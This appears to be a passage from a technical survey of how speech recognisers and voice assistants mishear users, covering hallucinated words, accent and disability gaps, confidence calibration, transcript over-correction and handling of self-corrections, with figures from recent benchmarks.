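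Many recognisers write a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from both the sound and the words already written. If a burst of noise fits every candidate sentence about equally badly, then by Bayes' rule the prior should decide between them, and the recogniser should write something that people often say. Similarly, if a recording breaks off too early, the recogniser may supply a likely ending, as in Tay and colleagues' example of "delete" becoming "delete all".

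Tay and colleagues measured these effects with WildASR, a collection of real human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one test, they inserted three or five short bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, without covering any words. Across seven recognisers, the average word error rate for English conversation rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean, where they counted wrong characters instead of words, the rate rose from about 20% to about 140%. A rate above 100% means that there were more errors than spoken characters, which is possible only if the recogniser adds many characters that the speaker didn't say. For English read aloud, the error rate rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%.

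The recognisers also struggled with short utterances, which matters because people often give assistants commands like "stop" and "next". On English utterances of fewer than six words, their word error rates ranged from 39% to 74%. Tay and colleagues report that, depending on the recogniser, hallucinations occurred in 21% to 39% of the short English utterances and in 6% to 12% of those that the researchers had cut off early. One recogniser added a negation, turning "no I can" into "no I can't". Human listeners made errors on only 4.7% of the collection's speech, so most of it was intelligible.

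Sayed and colleagues found far fewer hallucinations when they tested two NVIDIA recognisers on WildASR's English recordings with noise, echo, telephone distortion or accents. A simple rule flagged 301 suspicious transcripts, and a language model judged only 9 of them to be fluent inventions. It found 2 more in a sample of 1,400 other transcripts. The count may be lower partly because their definition was stricter, requiring the text to be well off the topic, and because they left out short and cut-off utterances. The type of recogniser may matter too. When they disabled parts of the two recognisers so that the text no longer followed the sound, the output became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 transcripts they checked was a fluent invention.

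Newer recognisers hallucinate less often. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI played recordings of background noise and of speech broken up by silence. The company's new gpt-4o-mini-transcribe model hallucinated about 90% less often than Whisper v2 and about 70% less often than earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the new model still invents words. The rates in WildASR may be too high for the newest systems, because Tay and colleagues did not test that model and OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* announced another generation of voice models in May 2026.

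### Whose speech is misheard

Speech recognisers add words that nobody said, and they do this more for some accents than others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on speakers with different accents. Whisper-large-v3 added almost 10 words for every 100 spoken with an Indian accent, compared with about 1 for US accents. Most of the additions were repetitions or small grammatical words, but about 9% changed the meaning. For example, "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A larger model is not always fairer, since the smaller Whisper-medium added only 1.5 words per 100 for the same speakers.

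Pauses can widen the gaps in accuracy between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers in the United States. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, but in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) report that African American users had trouble getting assistants to recognise what they wanted, and that the failures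 made them feel "othered".

Recognisers have improved since then, but the gap remains. Ginjala and colleagues used recordings of Americans who had all read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the results. All nine recognisers made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8% of white speakers'. It had the lowest error rate for Black speakers but also the widest relative gap between the two groups. Whisper-large-v3 got 10.3% and 9.4% wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

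Audio-native models also perform differently across accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 6.2% of spoken comprehension questions wrongly in General American voices and 11.9% in Mandarin-accented ones. The gap between age groups was smaller, at 3.2 percentage points. The test used questions rather than commands, so the figures do not show how often the model would take a wrong action.

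Age affects recognition inconsistently. The seven recognisers in Tay and colleagues' study got only 0.2% to 2.9% of words wrong for English speakers aged 50 and over, although older voices may be quieter, breathier or less steady. The group starts at 50, so the result may not apply to people in their eighties. For older Chinese speakers, the recognisers got between 19% and 53% of characters wrong. Children's speech was hard to recognise in both languages, and even the best recogniser got 18% of English-speaking children's words wrong.

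#### Stuttering

*STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five types of stuttering: blocks (the speaker briefly cannot get a sound out), prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections such as "um". A recogniser may write the repetitions down or leave them out, and its word error rate depends on which the tester counts as correct. A voice assistant needs the words the speaker intended, whereas a speech therapist may need every repetition.

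Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested eleven recognisers on interviews with people who stutter, scoring how well each transcribed the intended words and how well it preserved repetitions. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 did best on intended words but got 13.9% of them wrong, and Whisper large-v3 got 16.1% wrong. The recogniser that best preserved repetitions ranked fifth on intended words, with 27.4% wrong.

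Prolonged sounds caused the fewest errors, probably because a stretched word is still recognisable. Repeated fragments were harder, because recognisers transcribed them as words. One speaker's "I had therapy", with several repetitions of "the" and "th", became "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." In another recording, "you're a bully" became "you're bullied". Toyin and colleagues also report "Callier Center" becoming "Calgary center", a more familiar name replacing a less familiar one, much as Anna replaced Hannah. An assistant booking a taxi would not catch this error by checking that the destination exists, because Calgary is a real place.

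#### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech that results from impaired control of the speech muscles. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke. Many people with these conditions also find it hard to use a keyboard or touchscreen, so they may depend on voice control more than other users.

Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got about 1% to 2% of words wrong, which is as good as their results for typical speech. Error rates rose to between 18% and 32% for moderate dysarthria, and no service got below 51% for severe dysarthria. The recordings came from only eight people, and the four with severe dysarthria had average error rates ranging from 49% to 78%. The study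 also excluded utterances of one or two words, so its results don't show how well the services would recognise "stop" or "lights off".

An assistant may still recognise what kind of action a user with dysarthria wants. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,567 transcripts of dysarthric speech that contained at least one error. A classifier picked the same intent from the faulty transcript as from the correct one 82.5% of the time. A second program, which extracted details such as names and times, scored only 52 out of 100 for agreement with the correct transcript. Correcting the transcripts with a language model raised this score to about 60 at best. An assistant using such transcripts will often recognise that the user wants to send a parcel but get the address wrong.

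### One confidence threshold for everyone

Suppose an assistant acts when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise asks a question. This rule can serve some users much worse than others. The table gives invented figures for four users who make 1,000 requests each.

| User | Requests acted on at once | Share of these actions that are right | Wrong actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom misheard | 900 | 97% | 27 | 100 |
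| Often misheard, confidence accurate | 600 | 97% | 18 | 400 |
| Often misheard, confidence far too high | 900 | 85% | 135 | 100 |
| Often misheard, confidence somewhat too high | 700 | 88% | 84 | 300 |

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the assistant is right, so that interpretations held at 90% are right nine times in ten. The assistant's confidence is calibrated for the second user. It is low when the assistant has not heard her well, so she suffers few wrong actions but has to answer four times as many questions as the first user. The assistant is as likely to mishear the third user as the second, but its confidence doesn't drop when it does, so he gets five times as many wrong actions as the first user. The fourth user gets more questions and more wrong actions.

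Changing the threshold for everyone would not solve this. Lowering it would spare the second user some questions, but the assistant would make even more mistakes for the third. Raising it would have the opposite effect.

Confidence scores may be too high for some speakers because developers calibrate them against the system's accuracy on a collection of recordings. If most of the recordings come from people the recogniser handles well, a score of 0.9 may mean 90% accuracy for them but much less for someone with an unfamiliar accent.

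*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes this effect in speaker verification, where software uses a person's voice to check whether they are who they claim to be. With unfamiliar accents, the software became somewhat worse at telling voices apart, but its calibration worsened far more. The survey also describes a system with separate thresholds for men, women and children of different ages. The system wrongly rejected fewer people from the groups that a shared threshold had penalised, without accepting more impostors.

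*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) gives a similar example from software that detects voice disorders. When the researchers calibrated the software once for everybody, it rated most healthy older people as more likely than not to have a disorder. When they calibrated it separately for each group, it correctly gave uncertain results for most of these people. Separate calibration did not make it better at telling healthy voices from disordered ones.

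An assistant could do something similar by learning from each user's corrections how far to trust its confidence, without guessing the user's age or origin from their voice. For the third user in the table, this would replace many wrong actions with questions. But the assistant would not recognize his speech any better, so it might also mishear his spoken answers.

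## Correcting a transcript, and correcting it too far

A developer can add a step between the speech recogniser and the tool call to repair the transcript. Suppose a user says "call Joan's mobile". "Joan's" sounds exactly like "Jones", and "John's" is close to both. The recogniser writes "call Jones mobile", but the user's contacts include a Joan and nobody called Jones or John.

### Four ways to repair a name

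*Rescoring* reorders the recogniser's N-best list with the help of a language model. Yang, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet Speech*, give the formula:

score = (1 − λ) × log P(transcript | sound) + λ × log P(transcript)

The first probability comes from the recogniser. The second comes from the language model and measures how likely the sentence is as a piece of writing, whatever the recording sounds like. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model counts. At λ = 0.5 both count equally, and the order is the same as if the two probabilities were multiplied. With invented numbers, the request for Joan might look like this:

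| Transcript | Recogniser | Language model (relative) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| call Jones mobile | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| call Joan's mobile | 0.35 | 4 | 1.4 |
| call John's mobile | 0.20 | 40 | 8.0 |

The language model rightly lowers the score of the ungrammatical "Jones mobile", but it also scores "John" above "Joan" because people write about Johns far more often. It has no information about this user's contacts. Rescoring also cannot produce a transcript that is missing from the list.

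*Biasing* uses the contact list while the recogniser is still working. A recogniser keeps only a few unfinished candidates at each step, so it may drop a rare name early. *Contextual Biasing with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt Matching Algorithm* (2023) describes how the software adds a bonus to any candidate that starts to match a listed phrase, making the recogniser less likely to drop it. If the bonus triples the score of "call Joan's mobile" from 0.35 to 1.05, it overtakes "call Jones mobile" at 0.40. John gets no bonus because he is not in the contacts. The same technique works for song titles or the names of lamps.

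If the bonus is too large, the transcript includes contacts the user never mentioned, so that "play Tom Jones" becomes "play Tom Joan's". *WeNet 2.0* (2022) reports that, in a test on Mandarin recordings, a moderate bonus cut the error rate on sentences containing contact names from 14.9% to 7.7% and left other sentences unaffected. The largest bonus cut it to 6.5%, but raised the error rate on the other sentences from 7.5% to 8.1%. Biasing towards contacts works better when words such as "call" or "text" trigger it, according to the survey *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021). The word "play" would then not trigger it, so "Tom Jones" would not be changed to a contact's name.

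If the user knows a Joan, a John and a Jean, all three names get the bonus, so it no longer helps the recogniser choose between them. *Contextual Speech Recognition with Difficult Negative Training Examples* (2018), which uses the same request for Joan as an example, describes training a recogniser on the right name and similar-sounding wrong ones so that it learns to tell them apart.

*Matching by sound* happens after the recogniser has produced some text. The software converts "Jones" into speech sounds and looks for the closest entry in the contacts. "Joan's" matches exactly, while "John's" has a different vowel. Spelling would not separate the two, because without their apostrophes both are two letter changes away from "Jones". *Contextualization of ASR with LLM using phonetic retrieval-based augmentation* (2024) applies this method to voice assistants whose users may have thousands of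 names stored. A language model detects that the speech contains a personal name, the software retrieves the stored names that sound similar, and the model then interprets the speech again using that shortlist.

*Generative error correction* gives a language model the whole N-best list and has it write a new transcript. Chen Chen and colleagues set out the method in *HyPoradise* (2023), a collection that pairs five candidate transcripts of each recording with the correct one, to train models to produce the correct transcript from the candidates. If one candidate reads "call Jones mobile" and another "cold Joan's mobile", the model can combine them into "call Joan's mobile". It can also write a word that appears in none of the candidates, which helps when the right name is missing from the list, but the method doesn't check the new word against the audio.

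A list of valid names seems to help more than the freedom to rewrite. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) tested several methods on company earnings calls, where Whisper got 15.9% of the words in names wrong. The error rate was 15.8% when GPT-4o-mini could only choose among five transcripts, 13.8% when it could write a new one, and about 11% when it also had a list of names that might come up.

### Recent systems

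Kumar and Sachdeva's own system, RECOVER, combines several of these methods. It collects five transcripts of one recording and searches a list for up to 200 names that are spelled or sound like something in them. A language model picks the best transcript and proposes replacements. Ordinary code then rejects any replacement that is not on the list or is spelled too differently from the original, so "citeva" can become the company name "Cytiva", but "star" cannot. The language model then reviews the remaining edits.

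With GPT-4o, RECOVER cut errors in names from 15.9% to 9.8% on the earnings calls, and from 17.9% to 9.2% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, its error rate for names on the earnings calls was 11.4%, slightly worse than the 10.6% for a plain prompt with the same list of names. But the plain prompt changed 5.9% of all words, compared with 0.21% for RECOVER, and dropped more of what the speakers had said. RECOVER took a median of about six seconds per clip, and the clips lasted about a minute. A short command might take less time, but six seconds would be a long wait in a conversation.

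The Judge–Editor agent, which Zheng and colleagues built for dysarthric speech, relies on agreement between transcripts instead of a list of names. It compares the recogniser's five best candidate transcripts, keeps the parts where they agree, and rewrites or merges the parts where they differ. If all five begin with "call" but disagree about the name, the agent can change only the name. After training on dysarthric speech, it lowered the word error rate from 13.6% to 11.8%. Without that training, it did not lower the rate (13.7%). A version that could only choose between candidates and one that could only edit the top candidate each reached 13.3%, so most of the gain came from doing both.

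Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, describe a system that corrects a transcript without a list of names or several candidate transcripts. A language model first checks whether the transcript contains an error, and the system leaves it alone if the model finds none. Otherwise the model locates the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding alternatives and picks one that fits the sentence. In their example, "bread" in "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers" becomes "breed". The system then checks that the model completed every step in the required format, and keeps the original transcript if it did not. With GPT-4o, the share of wrong characters in one set of Mandarin transcripts fell from 5.1% to 4.3%.

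Users can also supply the correction themselves. Most recognisers transcribe "no, Megan, not Morgan" as a new sentence. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Agentic ASR that can use such a follow-up to correct the earlier transcript. The system transcribes the follow-up, then uses the conversation so far to fix any errors in it, since the recogniser may mishear the correction too. A language model then decides whether the user is confirming the transcript, saying something new or correcting it. If the user is correcting it, the system finds the words in question, works out the intended change and edits the text. A user who sees "call Jones mobile" could say "Joan, J-O-A-N", and the system would replace only the name.

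On one English collection, the share of transcripts with a wrong meaning fell from 21.5% to 12.4% after one spoken correction and to 7.0% after three. On Mandarin sentences containing names, it fell from 19.9% to 9.6% and then to 5.5%. Real users would probably see smaller gains, because the tests simulated the user with a language model that had the correct transcript and could spot errors a person might miss. Each test stopped once the same model judged the transcript correct, and the transcript was then counted as correct, so further rounds could not lower the score. When Jiang and colleagues substituted a smaller model, it sometimes rewrote more than the user had asked, and the word error rate on the English collection went up.

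### When the correction is the mistake

A system that corrects transcripts can also change words that were right, which engineers call *over-correction*. Fang and colleagues show that this can be severe when a language model receives only a plain request to correct the text. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, raised the character error rate on the Mandarin transcripts from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly by adding text. In one of their English examples, the model replaced "where is the nist hotel" with "Sorry, i can't answer this question." In another, the transcript broke off after "by saying", and the model added a quotation: "Due to their praise of maiden pure of teeming motherhood." An assistant would then treat the invented text as the user's words.

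Newer models follow instructions better, but they still damage correct transcripts. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts and those of a separate recogniser, with and without the recording. The table shows how often the model introduced at least one error into a transcript that had none.

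| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with sound | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Some of these errors are only spelling differences, such as a compound written as two words. Others change the meaning, as when the model turned a correct "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing". The two versions also had different instructions, so the sound may not explain the whole difference. But the text-only instructions were stricter, and required the model to leave anything doubtful unchanged.

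The word error rate can hide this damage. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts of the medical dictation, it lowered the error rate by 0.9 percentage points without the audio and by 0.8 points with it. The two versions look almost equally good by that measure, but one broke correct transcripts more than five times as often as the other.

Breaking correct transcripts matters more when the recogniser is good, because there are more of them to break. When Gemini corrected its own transcripts without the audio, it improved about a quarter of the faulty ones. Suppose a recogniser gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and a corrector completely repairs a quarter of the other 100. If it also breaks 12.8% of the correct transcripts, it fixes 25 and spoils 115, so the number of faulty transcripts rises from 100 to 190. To avoid making things worse, the corrector would have to break fewer than 2.8%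 of the correct transcripts. If the recogniser got 950 right, the limit would be 1.3%.

A bad correction can also be more dangerous than the error it replaces. In one medical recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". Gemini, working from the text alone, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Both versions have one wrong word, but an order for OxyContin might go through, while an order for oxyconosol would fail because no pharmacy stocks it, and the assistant would then have a reason to ask the user.

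Correction is most likely to introduce errors in rare words, for the same reason that Hannah's calls went to Anna. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to correct transcripts of speech by people with Parkinson's disease. The model changed a correctly transcribed "cub bear teased his papa" to "cub bear asked his papa". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data, and forms of "tease" only 7 times.

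The same corrector lowered the word error rate from 15.6% to 4.7% on sentences that many of the participants had read aloud, probably because it had learned to expect those sentences. On recordings from a different collection, it raised the error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%. An assistant's developer who tested a corrector only on common commands could miss this problem.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to let the corrector change only words to which the recogniser gave low confidence scores. Hernandez and colleagues trained a second version of their model with a confidence score beside every word. In one training example, "how" had a score of 1.00, "many" 0.85 and "rafelles" 0.61, and the correct output was "how many refills". After training, the model left "teased" unchanged, which the recogniser had scored at 0.99. On the unfamiliar collection, the error rate was 10.6%, slightly lower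 than with no correction. The scores prevented most of the harmful changes there but added few useful corrections.

This remedy depends on the recogniser being unsure when it is wrong, so confident mistakes get through. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive for Uncertainty* that a dropped word has no confidence score at all. They instead trained small detectors on the recogniser's internal signals. The detectors found 58% of errors caused by unfamiliar vocabulary or accents, while confidence scores found 24%. Their system then asks the speaker to repeat or spell the doubtful part instead of guessing.

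Asking a language model to look for errors before it corrects anything also helps, but not enough by itself. It cut DeepSeek-V2's error rate from 53.1% to 8.2%, which was still worse than the 5.1% for uncorrected transcripts. The rate fell to 4.7% only with all the stages that Fang and colleagues designed, including the return to the original when a check failed. Even then, the system introduced errors into 98 correct sentences while fixing 383 faulty ones, about one for every four it fixed. The final check tests whether the model followed the procedure, so a wrong answer reached by the right steps can pass. A developer could also keep the raw transcript beside the corrected one, so that a later step has the original "oxyconosol" as well as the corrected "OxyContin".

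Restricting replacements to a list of valid names stops a model from inventing names. Kumar and Sachdeva argue that this makes an incomplete list safe, because a name missing from it may go uncorrected but causes no new error. Their results only partly support this. On Common Voice, RECOVER raised the share of spoken names transcribed correctly from 70.1% to 84.2%, but the share of names in the transcripts that were wrong also rose, from 2.4% to 8.3%. A model can still choose the wrong name from a valid list. If the user really did want to call a plumber named Jones, who is not in her contacts, an assistant that matches names against her contacts would call Joan.

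Who benefits also depends on the list. When Kumar and Sachdeva removed three-quarters of the names from the earnings-call list, the reduction in name errors shrank from 28% to 8%. They warn that if a list omits names from particular languages or communities, those names will be transcribed as badly as before while recognition improves for everyone else.

Checking a transcript against the sound is more general because it needs no list. It let Gemini recover "seizure" from a transcript that read "see you soon", which nobody could have done reliably from the text alone. It can also make a model too cautious. Without the sound, Gemini used its own knowledge to correct "forxa" to the diabetes drug "Forxiga", but with the sound it left the error in place. Models can still overcorrect when they have the sound. GPT Audio, another model that Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested, had the recordings but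 introduced errors into 21% of the correct transcripts in one collection and 31% in another.

### Do audio-native models remove the problem?

An audio-native model may not need a separate correction step, because it has the sound available when it chooses a word. Some results support this. *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models combining a language model with audio input transcribed speech full of names much better than conventional recognisers did, and credited this to the language model's wider knowledge. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser working in noise wrote "Feet down" for "Heat down", and the cascade chose the wrong device and action. A model that took the audio directly could often recover the intended action in such cases.

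But when given a spoken request for "rap", the same model identified the right kind of action and filled in "rock", a similar and plausible value. This is over-correction even though there was no transcript to correct. A cascade can get such a value right if its recogniser transcribes it correctly. A model with access to the audio can also make the same mistakes as a cascade. When Billa asked in which city one might find a mountie at a subway, both Ultravox and the matching cascade misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

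Direct comparisons of transcription give mixed results. In Kudryavtsev and colleagues' tests, Gemini made fewer errors than a dedicated recogniser on synthetic Russian speech (2.4% against 4.0%), but more on Russian audiobooks (10.0% against 7.3%) and English medical dictation (17.7% against 16.1%). Voxtral, an open model with audio input, got 43.9% of the words in the dictation wrong, compared with 17.0% for the recogniser on the same clips.

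For names and codes, the choice of system matters more than whether it is a cascade or a model that takes in and produces speech directly. Bogavelli and colleagues measured how often voice agents verified a caller's identity, which depends on getting such details right. In calls without added noise or accents, the seven cascades succeeded 60% to 89% of the time, and the three direct models 83% to 93%. The weakest cascades often failed to finish the call. Among completed calls, the best cascade and the best direct model both reached 94%.

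Errors are not rare at either figure, and harder conditions make them more common. *τ-Voice* (2026) examined failed calls by agents that can listen and speak at the same time, and found that verifying the caller was the main obstacle. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025), in *Auto Review*, report a similar problem at a company that automates calls to health insurers, whose live system got names and reference numbers wrong in 10% to 13% of calls, for example by writing "Rina" for "Sabrina". Models that extracted these details directly from the recordings did poorly, so the company instead corrected the details using ten alternative transcripts.

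Combining the two designs may work better than using either alone. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave Gemini both the recording and a separate recogniser's transcript, the word error rate fell to 1.8% on the synthetic speech, 5.6% on the audiobooks and 14.5% on the medical dictation. All three rates were lower than those the recogniser or Gemini achieved alone.

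## Hesitations, restarts and self-corrections

When a user says "Book a flight to New York, um, no, Boston", the assistant has to work out which words she is taking back. It also has to avoid booking New York before she corrects herself.

### The parts of a self-correction

Elizabeth Shriberg's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Preliminaries to a Theory of Speech Disfluencies*, gave researchers a standard way to label the parts of a self-correction. The *reparandum* is the words that the speaker replaces. It ends at the *interruption point*, where fluent speech breaks off. An *interregnum*, which is a pause or an editing phrase such as "um", "no" or "I mean", may follow. The *repair* is the wording that replaces the reparandum.

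| Part | Words |
|---|---|
| Fluent beginning | Book a flight to |
| Reparandum | New York |
| Interregnum | um, no |
| Repair | Boston |

The interruption point, where the user breaks off, falls between "York" and "um". Deleting the reparandum (the words being corrected) and the interregnum (the filler before the correction) leaves "Book a flight to Boston", which is what the user wanted.

Real corrections are often harder to label. Editing phrases such as "no" are optional, and without one, "find flights to New York, Boston" could be a correction or a list. Speakers also don't mark which words they are replacing. In "book a table for six at seven, no, eight", "eight" probably replaces "seven", because that is the nearest number, but it could replace "six". The listener has to find earlier words that the new ones could sensibly replace.

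### Ignoring, waiting and replacing

Self-corrections are harder for a listener to handle than other disfluencies. With a filler, as in "play, um, some jazz", the listener only has to ignore a sound. A pause adds nothing to the transcript, but the listener has to recognise that the speaker hasn't finished.

When a speaker repeats a word, as in "call call Joan", the listener counts it once. This fails when the repetition is deliberate, as in a phone number with two fives in a row or a request to play "New York, New York".

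In a false start, the speaker abandons one request and begins another, as in "Can you check my... cancel my order." The assistant should drop the first request completely. A self-correction changes only part of the request. In "Book a flight to New York, no, Boston", the assistant has to drop "New York" but keep "book a flight to". If it treated this as a false start, it would be left with "Boston" and no action to perform. Treating a false start as a self-correction could merge two requests into one that the user never made.

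### When "no" is part of the request

Suppose a transcript without punctuation reads "order a pizza with peppers no onions". If the speaker ran the last two words together, she wants peppers and no onions. If she paused after "no", she wants onions instead of peppers. Only the rhythm of her speech distinguishes the two meanings. An audio-native model has access to that rhythm, but a cascade relies on the recogniser to put the comma in the right place.

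"Wait" causes a similar problem. In "text Sam wait for me outside", it is the first word of the message, so a program that removes "wait" as an editing phrase would send Sam "for me outside".

Even when the assistant correctly identifies a correction, it may still need the words that the speaker replaced. If a user says "Call Anna, no, her sister", deleting the reparandum ("Anna") and the interregnum ("no") leaves "Call her sister", which no longer shows whose sister to call. If the user mentioned Hannah a minute earlier, the assistant might call Hannah's sister. "Set an alarm for seven, no, half an hour earlier" has the same problem, because "half an hour earlier" doesn't specify a time without "seven". In both commands, the user no longer wants the original value, but the replacement depends on it. A safe clean-up would produce "Call Anna's sister" or leave the original sentence unchanged.

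### Detecting and removing disfluencies

The usual method uses a *tagger*, a program that labels each word in a sentence, to mark the words it classifies as disfluent. Ordinary code then deletes them. Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, object that deletion often breaks the grammar or loses part of the meaning. They also mention evidence that some self-corrections help language models understand a question, which would be another reason not to delete everything a tagger marks.

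Speech recognisers remove some disfluencies, but not all. When Kumar and colleagues ran Whisper and another recogniser on real conversations, about 30% of the transcribed sentences still contained a disfluency. They then trained a tagger to find disfluencies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. They tested it on sentences with disfluencies added by people and software, and on transcripts of real interviews. The table shows how often it labelled every word in a sentence correctly.

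| Language | Edited sentences | Real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.8% | 63.3% |
| Bengali | 85.8% | 32.7% |
| Marathi | 85.5% | 50.4% |

The tagger looks much better when scored word by word. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its marks that were right with the share of disfluent words it found, stayed above 0.92 even on real speech. But a sentence has many words, and one wrong deletion can change a command.

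Kumar and colleagues therefore used the tags as hints instead of deleting the marked words. A small language model received the sentence and its tags, and learned to write a fluent version. To discourage it from copying disfluent words, they added a penalty during training:

penalty = −log(1 − s)

Here s is roughly the probability that the model will write a disfluent word next. The penalty rises from about 0.01 when s is 0.01 to about 2.3 when s is 0.9, so the model learns to keep s low. With the language model Qwen2.5-3B, adding the penalty reduced the number of edits needed to turn the output into the correct fluent sentence. On real speech, the number of edits per 100 words fell from 9.5 to 6.0 in Hindi, from 20.3 to 16.2 in Bengali, and from 14.0 to 10.0 in Marathi. On the edited sentences, it was below 4 in all three languages.

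The model probably learned little about cases like Anna's sister from its training data. Software produced most of that data by inserting fillers, repetitions, false starts and corrections into fluent sentences. Each sentence was complete before the insertion, so its meaning seldom depended on the inserted words. A model trained this way learns to discard disfluent material, which is usually safe.

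An assistant may not need a separate step to remove hesitations and abandoned words. The language model that writes the tool call can process "New York, um, no, Boston" unedited, with both cities and the "no" as evidence of what the user meant. Removal is more useful when the transcript goes to a small model or a program that matches fixed patterns.

### Corrections in a finished recording

Language models can handle corrections well if they receive the whole recording before answering. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models that accept audio, along with a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. They turned 2,300 general-knowledge questions into synthetic speech, then added disfluencies or background sound. In a typical correction, the voice asks for the capital of Italy, says "No, wait, I mean", and then asks for the capital of France.

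One column of the table gives each system's accuracy on fluent questions. The others show the fraction of that accuracy the system kept, so 0.99 means it answered 99% as many questions correctly as it did with fluent questions.

| System | Fluent accuracy | Fillers | Pauses | Repetitions | Corrections | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 60.7% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
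| GPT-4o-audio | 61.7% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VocalNet-qwen25-7B | 39.0% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Mini-Omni | 11.3% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Average of the 22 models | – | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The cascade kept almost all of its accuracy when speakers corrected themselves. The average for the 22 models was much lower, partly because the smallest models tended to answer the question that the speaker had withdrawn. On average, the models kept 95% of their accuracy when the voice repeated whole words, but only 65% when it repeated sounds anywhere within words, which is a problem for people who stutter.

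The restart scores fall into two groups, with most models either near 0.2 or above 0.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker group focuses on the abandoned beginning. Another possible explanation is the length of the recordings, which had roughly 28 to 54 seconds of unrelated talk before the question. VocalNet-qwen25-7B uses Whisper's audio encoder, which takes in 30 seconds at a time. If such a model ignored everything after the first 30 seconds, it would miss the question, but it would do well when the question came before the irrelevant talk. In a test with that order, VocalNet-qwen25-7B kept 97% of its accuracy. A false start in a spoken command normally lasts a second or two, so the low restart scores may be a poor guide to how these models handle everyday requests.

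The corrections were also easier than many real ones. Each began with a clear phrase, followed by a complete new question, so a model could succeed by answering only the last question. That would not work for "New York, um, no, Boston", where the correction is a single word.

### Corrections in a live request

Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, the April 2026 test by Lin and colleagues, is closer to what an assistant has to do. Its 100 recordings come from 12 people, including non-native speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. The speakers acted out assigned situations in their own way, and nearly all used the microphone built into an everyday device. The requests involved travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and some needed a chain of tool calls. Simulated software answered each call instantly, so any delay came from the assistant.

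Six systems received each recording in real time. Five process speech directly, and the sixth passes it through Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesizer in turn. A system passed only if it called exactly the expected tools with every argument correct. GPT-4o judged the arguments and accepted numbers within 5% of the correct value, which is a loose standard for a bank transfer.

| System | All requests | Fillers | Pauses | False starts | Self-corrections | Tool called before the user finished |
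|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 62% | 56% | 67% | 59% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 58% | 35% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 42% | 47% | 17.9% |
| Cascade | 45% | 45% | 44% | 50% | 18% | – |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 58% | 29% | 41.6% |
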